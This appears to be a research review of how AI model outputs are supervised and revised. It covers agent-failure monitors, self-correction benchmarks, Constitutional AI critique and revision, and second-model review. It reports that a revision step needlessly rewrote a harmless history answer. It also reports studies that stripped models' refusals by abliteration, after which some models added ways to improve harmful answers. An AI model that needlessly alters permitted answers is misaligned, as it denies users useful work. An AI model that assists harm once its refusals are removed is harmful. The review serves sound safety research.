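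Failures can be much harder to recognise in time than they were in the simulated shop. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by programming agents. The decisive error typically came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came around step 16. A monitor that saw the run so far flagged 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before they became unrecoverable. Telling the monitor what the task required raised the share of failures it caught, early or late, from 18% to 29%. The shop's supervisors had the full task description and a checkpoint before every irreversible action, which may be why they intervened on nearly every failing run.

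### Rankings that depend on reasoning effort

Canale and Soulis set each model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before it answers, to the highest level that fitted a budget of 64,000 tokens per answer. For most models this was the maximum, but the Claude models could use up the whole budget at maximum effort without answering, so Canale and Soulis ran them at a lower level.

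That choice strongly affected the autopsy ranking. With a bigger budget and maximum effort, Claude Haiku 5.5's score rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would move it from last of 13 to fourth. GPT-6.1 Sol gained only 4.5 points between medium and maximum effort, which could be chance. Canale and Soulis didn't repeat this test with live supervision, so Haiku's third place there may also reflect its setting.

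Models can reason by very different amounts at the same effort setting. At maximum effort, DeepSeek wrote about 8,700 tokens per checkpoint and GPT-6.1 Sol about 1,000. The same setting name can also mean different things across models. According to *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on company data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treats medium effort as high, and Gemini 3.8 Flash treats extra-high as high.

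More reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy, so a developer can't assume the highest effort setting is best. In *CaveBench* (2026), which asks models about physical mechanisms shown in images, raising the effort from low to high increased Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared eight models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Every model failed some tasks at its highest setting that it had solved at its lowest, although some of these losses are probably chance because the results come from single runs. A supervisor's score therefore applies only to the model and setting tested, and a developer who changes the setting needs to test it again.

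### Which agents the supervisors watched

All 62 failing runs came from three agents: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (41), Claude Haiku 5.5 (11) and GPT-6 Luna (10). About two-thirds of the evidence on failing runs is therefore about supervising DeepSeek, which was also one of the two leading supervisors. A model might be unusually good at correcting its own mistakes or unusually likely to miss them, and the pooled scores can't show which.

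The agents worked with reasoning turned off, while the supervisors reasoned at length. So when DeepSeek supervised its own runs, some of the gain may have come from the added reasoning. It wrote about 79,000 tokens per run as a supervisor, and a developer might do as well by letting the agent reason with that many tokens instead. Canale and Soulis didn't test this.

A fourth and stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failing ones. A supervisor could therefore have scored well by recognising Qwen's style and leaving its runs alone. Canale and Soulis checked this by giving four of the supervisors six more successful runs from the weaker agents. False alarms were more common on Qwen's successes (16 of 90 reviews) than on the weaker agents' (5 of 59), the opposite of what this shortcut would produce. They also tried to collect stable failures from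 Qwen, but 210 attempts yielded none, so how well these supervisors would correct a stronger agent remains unknown.

To separate the overseer's contribution from the agent's, an experimenter has to pair several overseers with several agents. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, did this on a small scale with HiSentinel, an overseer that checks a programming agent's actions before they run. It can let an action through, withhold it and suggest a correction, or pause for a human. They compared it with SWE-PRM, which gives feedback after every five actions. Each method used a smaller and a larger overseer model, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. These are the shares of 50 programming tasks solved:

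| Overseer | Qwen3-Coder | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% |
| HiSentinel, smaller | 36% | 26% |
| HiSentinel, larger | 44% | 30% |
| SWE-PRM, smaller | 32% | 22% |
| SWE-PRM, larger | 20% | 24% |

HiSentinel helped both agents, and the larger version helped both more. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's result from 60% to 66%. With SWE-PRM, which overseer model worked better depended on the agent. The larger overseer lowered Qwen3-Coder's result by 10 points and raised Devstral's by 4.

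With Qwen3-Coder, the larger HiSentinel produced eight recoveries and one disruption, while the larger SWE-PRM produced one recovery and six disruptions. There was no placebo, so some of these changes may be due to chance. When the researchers reused stored calculations to save computing, Qwen3-Coder with HiSentinel solved 18 tasks instead of 22. That four-task difference is larger than Devstral's two-task gain from the larger SWE-PRM, so the evidence that SWE-PRM harms one agent and helps the other is weak.

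## A model asked to revise its own answer

In the simplest revision step, which needs no separate overseer, the harness shows a model its own answer and prompts it to check the answer and change it if necessary. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new information, such as a test result or somebody else's opinion, between the two answers. In 2023 it mostly lowered accuracy. With newer models it often helps on tasks where an answer is easy to check, but it still lowers accuracy on others.

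### The early losses

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four models answer questions, review their answers, and answer again using the reviews, for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent before revision, after one round and after two, on the GSM8K maths problems and on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

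| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.9 → 75.1 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 38.1 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 91.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 79.5 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 → 88.0 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.5 → 83.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0 → 43.5 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 37.5 → 36.5 |

Every model lost accuracy on both sets, but by very different amounts. The GPT-4 models answered only 200 questions from each set, so a loss of 2.5 points is five questions and could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 lost too much accuracy on CommonSenseQA for chance to explain it.

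The wording of the review request mattered too. On GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy fell to 43.5% after one round when the model was asked to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. On CommonSenseQA, the first wording gave the higher accuracy, 37.5% compared with 24.0% for the second.

Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains depended on access to the correct answers. The test harness used those answers to stop revision as soon as the model was right, so revision could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but better reasoning may explain little of this gain. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer would, on average,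 fix half its errors within two tries, compared with the 57% that GPT-3.5 fixed.

Another published gain from revision came from a weak first prompt. On a constrained writing task, the revision prompt stated requirements that the first prompt had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8, compared with the published 67.0 for revised drafts. Revising the new drafts lowered their score to 75.1.

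### Gains where answers are easy to check

Newer models do better. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on several kinds of task. One was SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding them can be very hard, but checking a proposed set only takes substitution. Another was the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The recovery rate r and disruption rate d below are calculated from the paper's counts.

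| Model | SAT accuracy | r | d | BBEH accuracy | r | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | 1% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | 1% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3% |

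On SAT, all five models gained accuracy and hardly ever changed a right answer to a wrong one. On BBEH, Mistral and Claude lost accuracy, but their losses amount to about five and two questions out of 400, respectively, so the evidence of harm is weak. The models differ far more clearly in how often they changed right answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected the smallest share of its errors but still gained 3.8 points because it kept most of its right answers.

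Stav and colleagues also had two language models score each BBEH subtask for how easily an answer can be checked. Average gains tended to be larger on the more checkable subtasks (rank correlation of 0.65). The comparison between SAT and BBEH is less controlled, since only the BBEH protocol included a written critique.

Revision can raise a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't recognise its errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. Because 89% of its first answers were wrong, correcting 12% of them more than made up for the losses. The exam's makers selected questions that leading models got wrong, so first answers may well be less accurate than guesses. If they are, almost any change of answer is an improvement on average.

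In other tests, revision still often lowers accuracy. In Zhang's tests of 29 open-weight models, it did so in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a set of causal inference problems. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, found that revision by five models without extended reasoning worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In about 70% of cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised a problem that wasn't there. The net loss was 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, as one would expect if models start with more right answers on easy questions.

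Revision has both raised and lowered the scores of models trained to reason at length. In Zhang's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K, while a related Llama-based model lost 1.8 on BoolQ. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that further self-correction adds little for reasoning models and takes a lot of time. So losses like those of 2023 still occur, but they are no longer the general rule. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026.

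The evidence is mixed on whether weaker models are better at fixing their own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected a share of their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times that of a stronger DeepSeek model. It suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper. On SAT, however, the weakest of the five models had the lowest recovery rate and the strongest had the highest.

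### When the second answer is merely readable

Benchmarks usually use a program to extract the final answer from a model's text. If the model runs out of tokens before it states an answer, the program marks the response wrong. A second pass may then appear to correct the answer just by stating it.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate this effect from real changes of answer:

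change in accuracy = content effect + format gain − format loss

The content effect covers only cases where the program can read both answers. It is the share of all cases that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. The format gain is the share of all cases with an unreadable first answer and a right second one, and the format loss is the share with a right first answer and an unreadable second one. The total change equals the content effect plus the format gain minus the format loss.

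Chen and colleagues had models with 0.8 to 12 billion parameters revise their answers on several benchmarks. In the 12 combinations of model and task where an appreciable share of first answers was unreadable, changes in format affected the results more than changes in content. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, the effect of changes in content was close to zero. The two smallest models did change the content of their answers, often for the worse. Changing the prompts could reverse the apparent effect of revision. With one set of prompts, revision seemed harmful because the revised answers tended to break off early. With repaired prompts, it seemed helpful because the remaining failures were mostly in the first answers.

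To test whether format explains the gap between the total change and the content effect, the researchers forced a readable answer from reasoning the models had already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap, so format explains most of it, though perhaps not all. Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, showed total gains of up to 27.5 points with a content effect of exactly zero, but that part of the experiment was small.

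One of the largest gains in Zhang's data is doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after revision, but Yang and colleagues had measured 71.0% on the same benchmark for its predecessor before any revision. The 17.4% therefore probably reflects unreadable or unfinished answers more than bad arithmetic. An unchanged score can also mislead. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, but in 432 cases the harness kept the first answer by default because the model had not stated a clear decision, so the unchanged score is weak evidence that the model stands by its answers.

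The counts from Stav and colleagues also don't separate format from content, so part of their gains could come from corrected formatting. A developer can easily check this by comparing the number of answers the program couldn't read before revision with the number after.

### How readily a model changes its answer

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measures how often five models change an answer in self-correction, where a model reviews its own answer, and in debate, where three copies of a model see one another's answers over five rounds. Comparing gpt-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most informative because they started with similar accuracy on hard competition maths (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

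| Share of answers changed | gpt-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, debate | 9.2% | 1.3% | 7.3 |
| MATH, self-correction | 10.2% | 1.2% | 8.3 |
| GPQA, debate | 8.4% | 1.7% | 4.9 |
| GPQA, self-correction | 21.7% | 5.2% | 4.2 |

Nilayam and colleagues conclude that the threshold for treating an earlier answer as an error is a stable trait of a model and protocol. Here, gpt-4.1 consistently revises more than Gemini, and the ratio between their rates is roughly stable on each set of questions, but the rates vary. Both models changed two and a half to three times as many GPQA answers in self-correction as in debate. Gemini's self-correction rates are also based on only 9 and 27 changed answers. A developer could reasonably expect gpt-4.1 to revise more than Gemini on a new task, but couldn't predict how much more.

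The paper calls every changed answer a "detection", even if there was no error to detect. It also stresses that most changes (53% to 94%, depending on the model, task and protocol) end in a wrong answer. Accuracy can still rise, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower it. When copies of gpt-4.1 debated problems from AIME, a maths competition, 84% of their changes ended in a wrong answer, yet accuracy rose by 8.5 points, partly because the copies voted on the final answer.

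The effect of revision depends on how many of the changed answers were right to begin with, and the paper's figures for this conflict. It reports that under 2% of all changes were to right answers. But when gpt-4.1 revised its own GPQA answers, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. Over three runs it changed 126 answers, and about 43 of these ended right, so they must have been recoveries. For accuracy to fall by two points, about 55 others must have gone from right to wrong. That is 44% of the changes, and the dozen or so unreadable answers are too few to explain the difference. On these numbers, gpt-4.1 recovered about 22% of its errors and disrupted about 14% of its right answers, which lowered accuracy because two-thirds of its answers were right at the start.

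Instructions change these rates within a single model. Zhang asked 11 models to revise the same BoolQ answers with five different requests, ranging from firmly encouraging the model to keep its answer to firmly encouraging it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, and pushing harder for a switch added more disruptions than recoveries. Reply length may also matter. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that it determines whether a model gives in or corrects itself after pushback.

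### Errors a model could fix but leaves alone

A model that keeps a wrong answer may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message states that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the model's own reply begins with that statement, and the model continues from there. Models typically correct the user, but often finish their own reply without correcting the error.

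Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. On altered GSM8K solutions, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the error was the user's and 18% when it was their "own". Accuracy on their "own" errors ranged from 58% for Qwen2.5-72B to 1% for Mistral Small 24B. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

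Adding the single word "Wait" after the error raised average accuracy on the GSM8K set from 18% to 80%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and they often begin with such a word unprompted. Tsui attributes this difference to training data, since ordinary training conversations almost never contain a correction, whereas records of reasoning contain dozens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such records cut its blind spot by 76%.

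Every test began with an error, so these results don't show how often a model that writes "Wait" after a right answer would abandon it. The models also didn't make most of these errors themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models fixed only 4% to 11%. The rest may have been too hard for them, but whose work it is also seems to matter. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B flagged 17% of its own flawed reasoning and 44% of another model's, which is one reason to have a different model do the revision.

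### Telling harmful revisions from useful ones

Hu (2026) argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that when revision corrects some answers and spoils others, discarding only the harmful changes is no easier than knowing which first answers were right.

Suppose each question has a single right answer, and consider only the cases where the model changed its answer. Changing a right answer makes it wrong, and changing a wrong answer can't lower accuracy, so a revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. In these cases, any score therefore separates harmful revisions from the others exactly as well as it separates right first answers from wrong ones.

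In one of Hu's examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly explained that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the reverse explanation after being shown that three others had chosen it. A filter could block this switch only by identifying the original explanation as correct.

In Hu's study, models revised their answers after seeing how a group had voted, without the reasons for the votes, rather than after reviewing their own answers. This affects how often they revised and in which direction, but the argument holds whatever prompted the change. Hu labels every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, even when the new answer is also wrong. Those changes don't improve accuracy, so even a perfect filter would improve it less than the label suggests.

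How much a filter can achieve depends on how well a model's signals distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Hu measured this with AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, using signals such as stated confidence and the probability the model gave its answer. The questions came from ARC, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

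| Model | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.77 | 0.85 |

More elaborate methods didn't help much. A classifier trained on a model's internal activations scored 0.81 to 0.83, within the same range. A classifier given the model's written reason for the change scored 0.46, no better than chance. Hu also shifted the activations along the direction that distinguishes right from wrong answers. Moderate shifts changed how often the models revised, but harmful and useful revisions rose and fell together. Larger Qwen2.5 models did better than the smallest, but the improvement levelled off, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 0.81 on ARC and 0.67 on TruthfulQA. All of these are older open models, so newer ones may be better at detecting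 their own errors.

An imperfect filter on revisions can increase the number of right answers, but whether it does depends on the model, even with the same mix of revisions. In one ARC test, Qwen2.5-7B revised 333 right answers and 119 wrong ones. Accepting every revision would reduce the number of right answers by at least 214. Hu measured an AUROC of 0.86 for separating harmful revisions from the others with this model. Under a standard bell-curve model of the scores, which Hu also uses in simulations, a filter of that quality could block 78% of the harmful revisions and wrongly block 22% of the others. It would let through 74 harmful revisions and 93 others, a net gain of at most 18 right answers over keeping every first answer. At an AUROC of 0.72, Hu's average across models, the same calculation lets through 113 harmful revisions and 79 others, a net loss of at least 35.

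Zhang tested a related method, a gate that uses the first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the gate. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal inference, revising every time raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but using the gate left it at 56.1%. Gating is harder in one respect, because it requires predicting both that the answer is wrong and that a second attempt would fix it. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the records don't show for every setting that the test data were separate from the data used to choose the gate.

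### What outside evidence changes

Hu recommends adding information before the revision, such as retrieved documents or the verdict of an independent checker. This doesn't refute the argument, because a revision is still harmful exactly when the first answer was right, and a filter still has to identify those answers. But the filter is now limited by the accuracy of the evidence rather than by the model's ability to judge its own answers. For example, a failed test can show that code is wrong even when the model is highly confident in it.

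Hu hardly tests this. The one measured improvement came from the makeup of the group, with a unanimously wrong group causing about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. Breaking up the false consensus removes misleading pressure but gives the model no new evidence about the question.

Other experiments provide better support. When Huang and colleagues gave the harness the correct answers, which are perfect evidence, losses became gains for both models tested that way. Imperfect evidence can also help, as test runs did in Jin and Chen's code-review filter.

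In the SAT experiments, however, the models had a reliable way to check their own answers without outside help, by substituting values into the formula. A model's knowledge of its errors therefore depends on the task and on whether the model carries out the check.

### Critique and revision of harmful answers

A harmful answer may contain no factual error, so the model has a different judgement to make. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method in which a model revises its own answers using a short list of written principles called a constitution. The model answers a request, criticises its answer in the light of one principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the requests and the rewritten answers. Later, an AI model picks the less harmful of two answers, and the researchers use these choices for further training. People write the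 principles but don't label individual answers for harmfulness. Bai and colleagues found that answers were less harmful when the model wrote a critique before revising than when it revised directly.

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Xue Zhang, 2025, not the Zhang of the BoolQ tests) gives an example. A user asks which bank robbers were the most effective over the years and got away with it. The model starts a list with John Dillinger. Asked whether its answer contains anything offensive or harmful, it replies that the content isn't offensive but that "most effective" might glorify crime. The rewritten answer opens with the seriousness of crime and its effect on society.

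The example also shows how the revision step can make a model less helpful. The model rewrote its answer to a history question even though the critique identified nothing offensive in it. The revision doesn't add to the number of harmful answers, but it may well reduce the number of useful ones, which an experiment with only dangerous requests can't measure.

### Four small models with their refusals removed

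Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, applied critique and revision to four open models as they answered, without further training. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse by abliteration, which deletes one direction from a model's internal activations. They gave each model 90 dangerous requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, spread evenly over six categories of harm. The last column below gives scores on a test of everyday moral judgement before and after abliteration.

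| Model | Harm reduction from revision | Typical failure | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Strongest, with no harmful answers left in several categories | Both of the failures below | 56.8% → 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Strong | Noticed the harm, then added warnings but kept the content | 60.2% → 59.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Limited | Did not notice the harm | 73.7% → 71.8% |
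| Qwen2.5-7B | Limited | Did not notice the harm | 73.7% → 53.7% |

The two models that gained most are both built on Llama. The one trained to reason did better, which may mean that reasoning before the critique helps. Some critiques from Gemma and Qwen included ways to improve the harmful answer.

Qwen's poor self-criticism may be due to abliteration, which damaged it much more than the Llama models and lowered its moral judgement score almost to chance. The result therefore may not apply to ordinary Qwen models, which might do much better. This explanation fits Gemma less well because its moral judgement score fell by only two points, although it lost seven to ten points on some other safety tests. Gemma also lacks support for the separate system instructions that the other models received.

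The damaged models still had some knowledge of harm. Qwen almost always said no when asked whether an action was wrong, yet it classified harmful situations fairly well in a multiple-choice test. As with Tsui's blind spot, the model had an ability that the revision step didn't draw on. A critique that asks specific multiple-choice questions might work better for Qwen, but Chacón Menke and Tan didn't test one.

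The researchers also did not measure how revision affected helpfulness, since all 90 requests were dangerous. They had reworded their instructions after earlier versions led models to flag and change harmless answers.

### Training on the revisions

A bad revision made while answering affects only that answer, but faults in revisions used as training data can spread to every later answer. Xue Zhang trained Llama 3-8B on its own revisions. It is much smaller than the model in the original work, which had about 52 billion parameters. Llama revised its answers to about 11,000 provocative questions, and Zhang trained it on 10,000 of the revised answers. GPT-4o then chose the less harmful of two answers to each question in another set, and Zhang used about 5,000 of these choices for a second round of training.

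| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| Conversation score, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Conversation score, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Conversation score, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell by 29 percentage points, or about 41% of its starting value. The average conversation score, on a ten-point scale, fell by 9.8%. GPT-4o's choices contributed to the final model, so the safety gain can't all be attributed to self-revision.

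Xue Zhang attributes the loss of helpfulness to the model declining some questions, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The conversation score comes from MT-Bench, which consists mostly of ordinary tasks such as writing and maths, and nearly all of the loss was in the second turn. The trained model also sometimes ended an answer by wishing the user a great day over and over. It seems to have learned this repetition from the training data, where many of the revised answers ended in strings of repeated emojis. Removing those strings before training might recover some of the lost helpfulness without reducing safety.

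The paper suggests that larger models avoid this problem, but only one model was trained. Llama models became safer in both experiments, one at the time of answering and the other through training. The loss of helpfulness is known only for the trained Llama 3-8B, and neither experiment shows how much an undamaged Gemma or Qwen model would gain.

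## A second model that revises the first model's draft

A developer who doubts that a model can correct its own answers may have a second model, usually a stronger one, revise them. If accuracy then rises, the second model may have fixed the first one's mistakes, but a stronger model would also get more answers right without seeing the draft. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) separated these explanations. On multiple-choice questions, the second model did about as well without the draft. In programming, it did better with an empty template than with the first model's program.

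### Four conditions and three differences

Ning and colleagues measured accuracy on the same tasks under four conditions.

| Condition | Who answers | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | First model | The question |
| x₂ | Second model | The question, the first model's draft and a request to review and improve it |
| x₃ | Second model | The question |
| x₄ | Second model | The same as in x₂, but with a placeholder instead of the draft |

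The placeholder has the form of a draft but no useful content. For a multiple-choice question, it consists of two generic reasons and an arbitrary answer letter. For a programming problem, it is a valid program that does nothing. The gain from revision, x₂ − x₁, then splits into three parts:

x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The first part, re-solving, is how much better the second model does on its own. The second, scaffold, is the effect of asking the model to review an empty draft. The third, content, is the effect of replacing the empty draft with the real one.

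In one test, GPT-5-mini revised Gemini Flash Lite's answers to 198 GPQA science questions. Flash Lite alone got 122 right, and GPT-5-mini alone got 151. GPT-5-mini got 148 right with the placeholder and 157 with the real draft. Revision therefore added 35 right answers:

157 − 122 = (151 − 122) + (148 − 151) + (157 − 148) = 29 − 3 + 9

GPT-5-mini would have supplied 29 of the 35 without any draft. With the real draft, it got 16 questions right that it had missed with the placeholder, but it missed seven that it had got right. The net gain of nine may be chance.

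### Little use for a weak draft on multiple-choice questions

Ning and colleagues tested a second pair, in which Gemini Flash revised GPT-4o-mini's drafts. They also used 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and 1,054 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the three effects in percentage points.

| Tasks and models | First model alone | Second model alone | Revision | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
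|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA** | | | | | | |
| Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 61.6 | 76.3 | 79.3 | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 33.3 | 89.9 | 87.4 | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| **HLE** | | | | | | |
| Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 12.6 | 17.5 | 20.2 | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 11.3 | 41.7 | 37.5 | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | | |
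| Flash Lite → GPT-5-mini | 50.6 | 61.1 | 83.9 | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini → Gemini Flash | 28.5 | 43.1 | 78.1 | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

On GPQA and HLE, only re-solving had a statistically significant effect. Revision by Gemini Flash raised GPT-4o-mini's GPQA score by 54 points, but Gemini Flash scored slightly higher when it answered the questions itself. A developer with access to Gemini Flash could skip the draft and save a model call.

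The content effect can be near zero even if the second model used the drafts, because gains from right drafts can offset losses from wrong ones. The paper's counts for each pattern of right and wrong answers let us separate the two cases. On the 51 HLE questions where GPT-4o-mini's draft was right, Gemini Flash got 29 right with the draft and 24 with the placeholder. On the 400 where the draft was wrong, it got 140 right with the draft and 156 with the placeholder. Right drafts may have helped a little and wrong ones hurt a little, though differences this small could also be chance.

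The stronger model also spoiled many right answers. On HLE, GPT-5-mini corrected 71 of Flash Lite's 394 wrong answers but turned 37 of its 57 right answers into wrong ones. Some of those 57 were probably lucky guesses, which a second model wouldn't necessarily repeat.

### Worse than an empty program

In programming, both content effects were negative and statistically significant. The second model still did much better when reviewing a weak draft than when attempting the task directly, but it did better still when reviewing an empty program. The same outcome counts show which drafts made the results worse.

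| Problems solved by the second model | With the draft | With the empty program |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini reviewing Flash Lite** | | |
| Draft right (533 problems) | 516 | 514 |
| Draft wrong (521 problems) | 368 | 403 |
| **Gemini Flash reviewing GPT-4o-mini** | | |
| Draft right (300 problems) | 296 | 298 |
| Draft wrong (754 problems) | 527 | 608 |

Correct drafts made almost no difference, because the second model could solve nearly all of those problems without them. Wrong drafts reduced the number of problems it solved by 35 in one pair and 81 in the other. Ning and colleagues suggest that the second model anchors on the draft's structure, for example by keeping a fragile way of reading the input instead of rewriting it. For GPT-5-mini, the content effect was −0.6 points on easy problems and −5.1 on hard ones. If a developer can run drafts on a few test cases, it may be worth discarding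 those that fail instead of passing them to the second model.

The scaffold effect is harder to take at face value, because an empty program contains no help with the problem, yet it raised Gemini Flash's success rate from 43.1% to 86.0%. Ning and colleagues think it turns the task into repair, which encourages the model to submit a complete program that handles input and output correctly. Their counts fit this explanation. On its own, GPT-5-mini failed 214 problems that the weaker Flash Lite had solved, but with the empty program it failed only 12 of them. Many of the 214 failures may therefore have come from the form of the program rather than the reasoning, much like the unreadable first answers in some experiments on self-correction.

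A more generic empty program, which didn't name the required function, worked almost as well (86.4% and 85.1%), so the function name doesn't explain the effect. The experiment can't show whether the review request or the empty program matters more, because the second model always got both or neither. If better instructions raised the direct attempt's score to about 86%, most of the scaffold effect would count as re-solving instead, and the programming results would look like the multiple-choice ones.

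### When the reviewer is the weaker model

Ning and colleagues also swapped the roles in each pair, so that the weaker model revised the stronger one's drafts.

| Tasks and models | First model alone | Second model alone | Revision | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HLE** | | | | |
| GPT-5-mini → Flash Lite | 18.0 | 14.2 | 16.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemini Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 11.1 | 22.0 | +12.0 |
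| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | |
| GPT-5-mini → Flash Lite | 59.5 | 52.2 | 64.6 | +3.2 |
| Gemini Flash → GPT-4o-mini | 43.7 | 28.2 | 51.6 | +25.1 |

The content of a strong draft helped the weaker model significantly in three of these four cases, and in both pairs on GPQA. But even when a draft helps the reviewer, the revision can be less accurate than the draft. On HLE, GPT-4o-mini scored twice as high with Gemini Flash's drafts as without them, but its revisions lowered the accuracy of those drafts from 41.7% to 22.0%.

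In programming, by contrast, the weaker reviewer improved the stronger model's draft in both pairs. Each pair also did better than either model alone, as it did when the stronger model revised the weaker one's draft, but here the draft's content contributed to the gain. The stronger models' direct attempts seem to have failed partly on form, so the reviewers may mostly have completed or tidied programs that were nearly right.

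A weaker reviewer did harm when the first model made few mistakes. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. The reviewer could read the draft but not run it.

| Writer | Reviewer | Success rate | Recoveries | Disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% → 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
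| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% → 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% → 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% → 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 raised the success rate by 12.9 points when it reviewed its own drafts and lowered the rate by 8.6 points when it reviewed Claude's. Both changes were statistically significant. A developer who had tested GPT-5.5 as a reviewer only on its own drafts would have wrongly expected it to improve Claude's.

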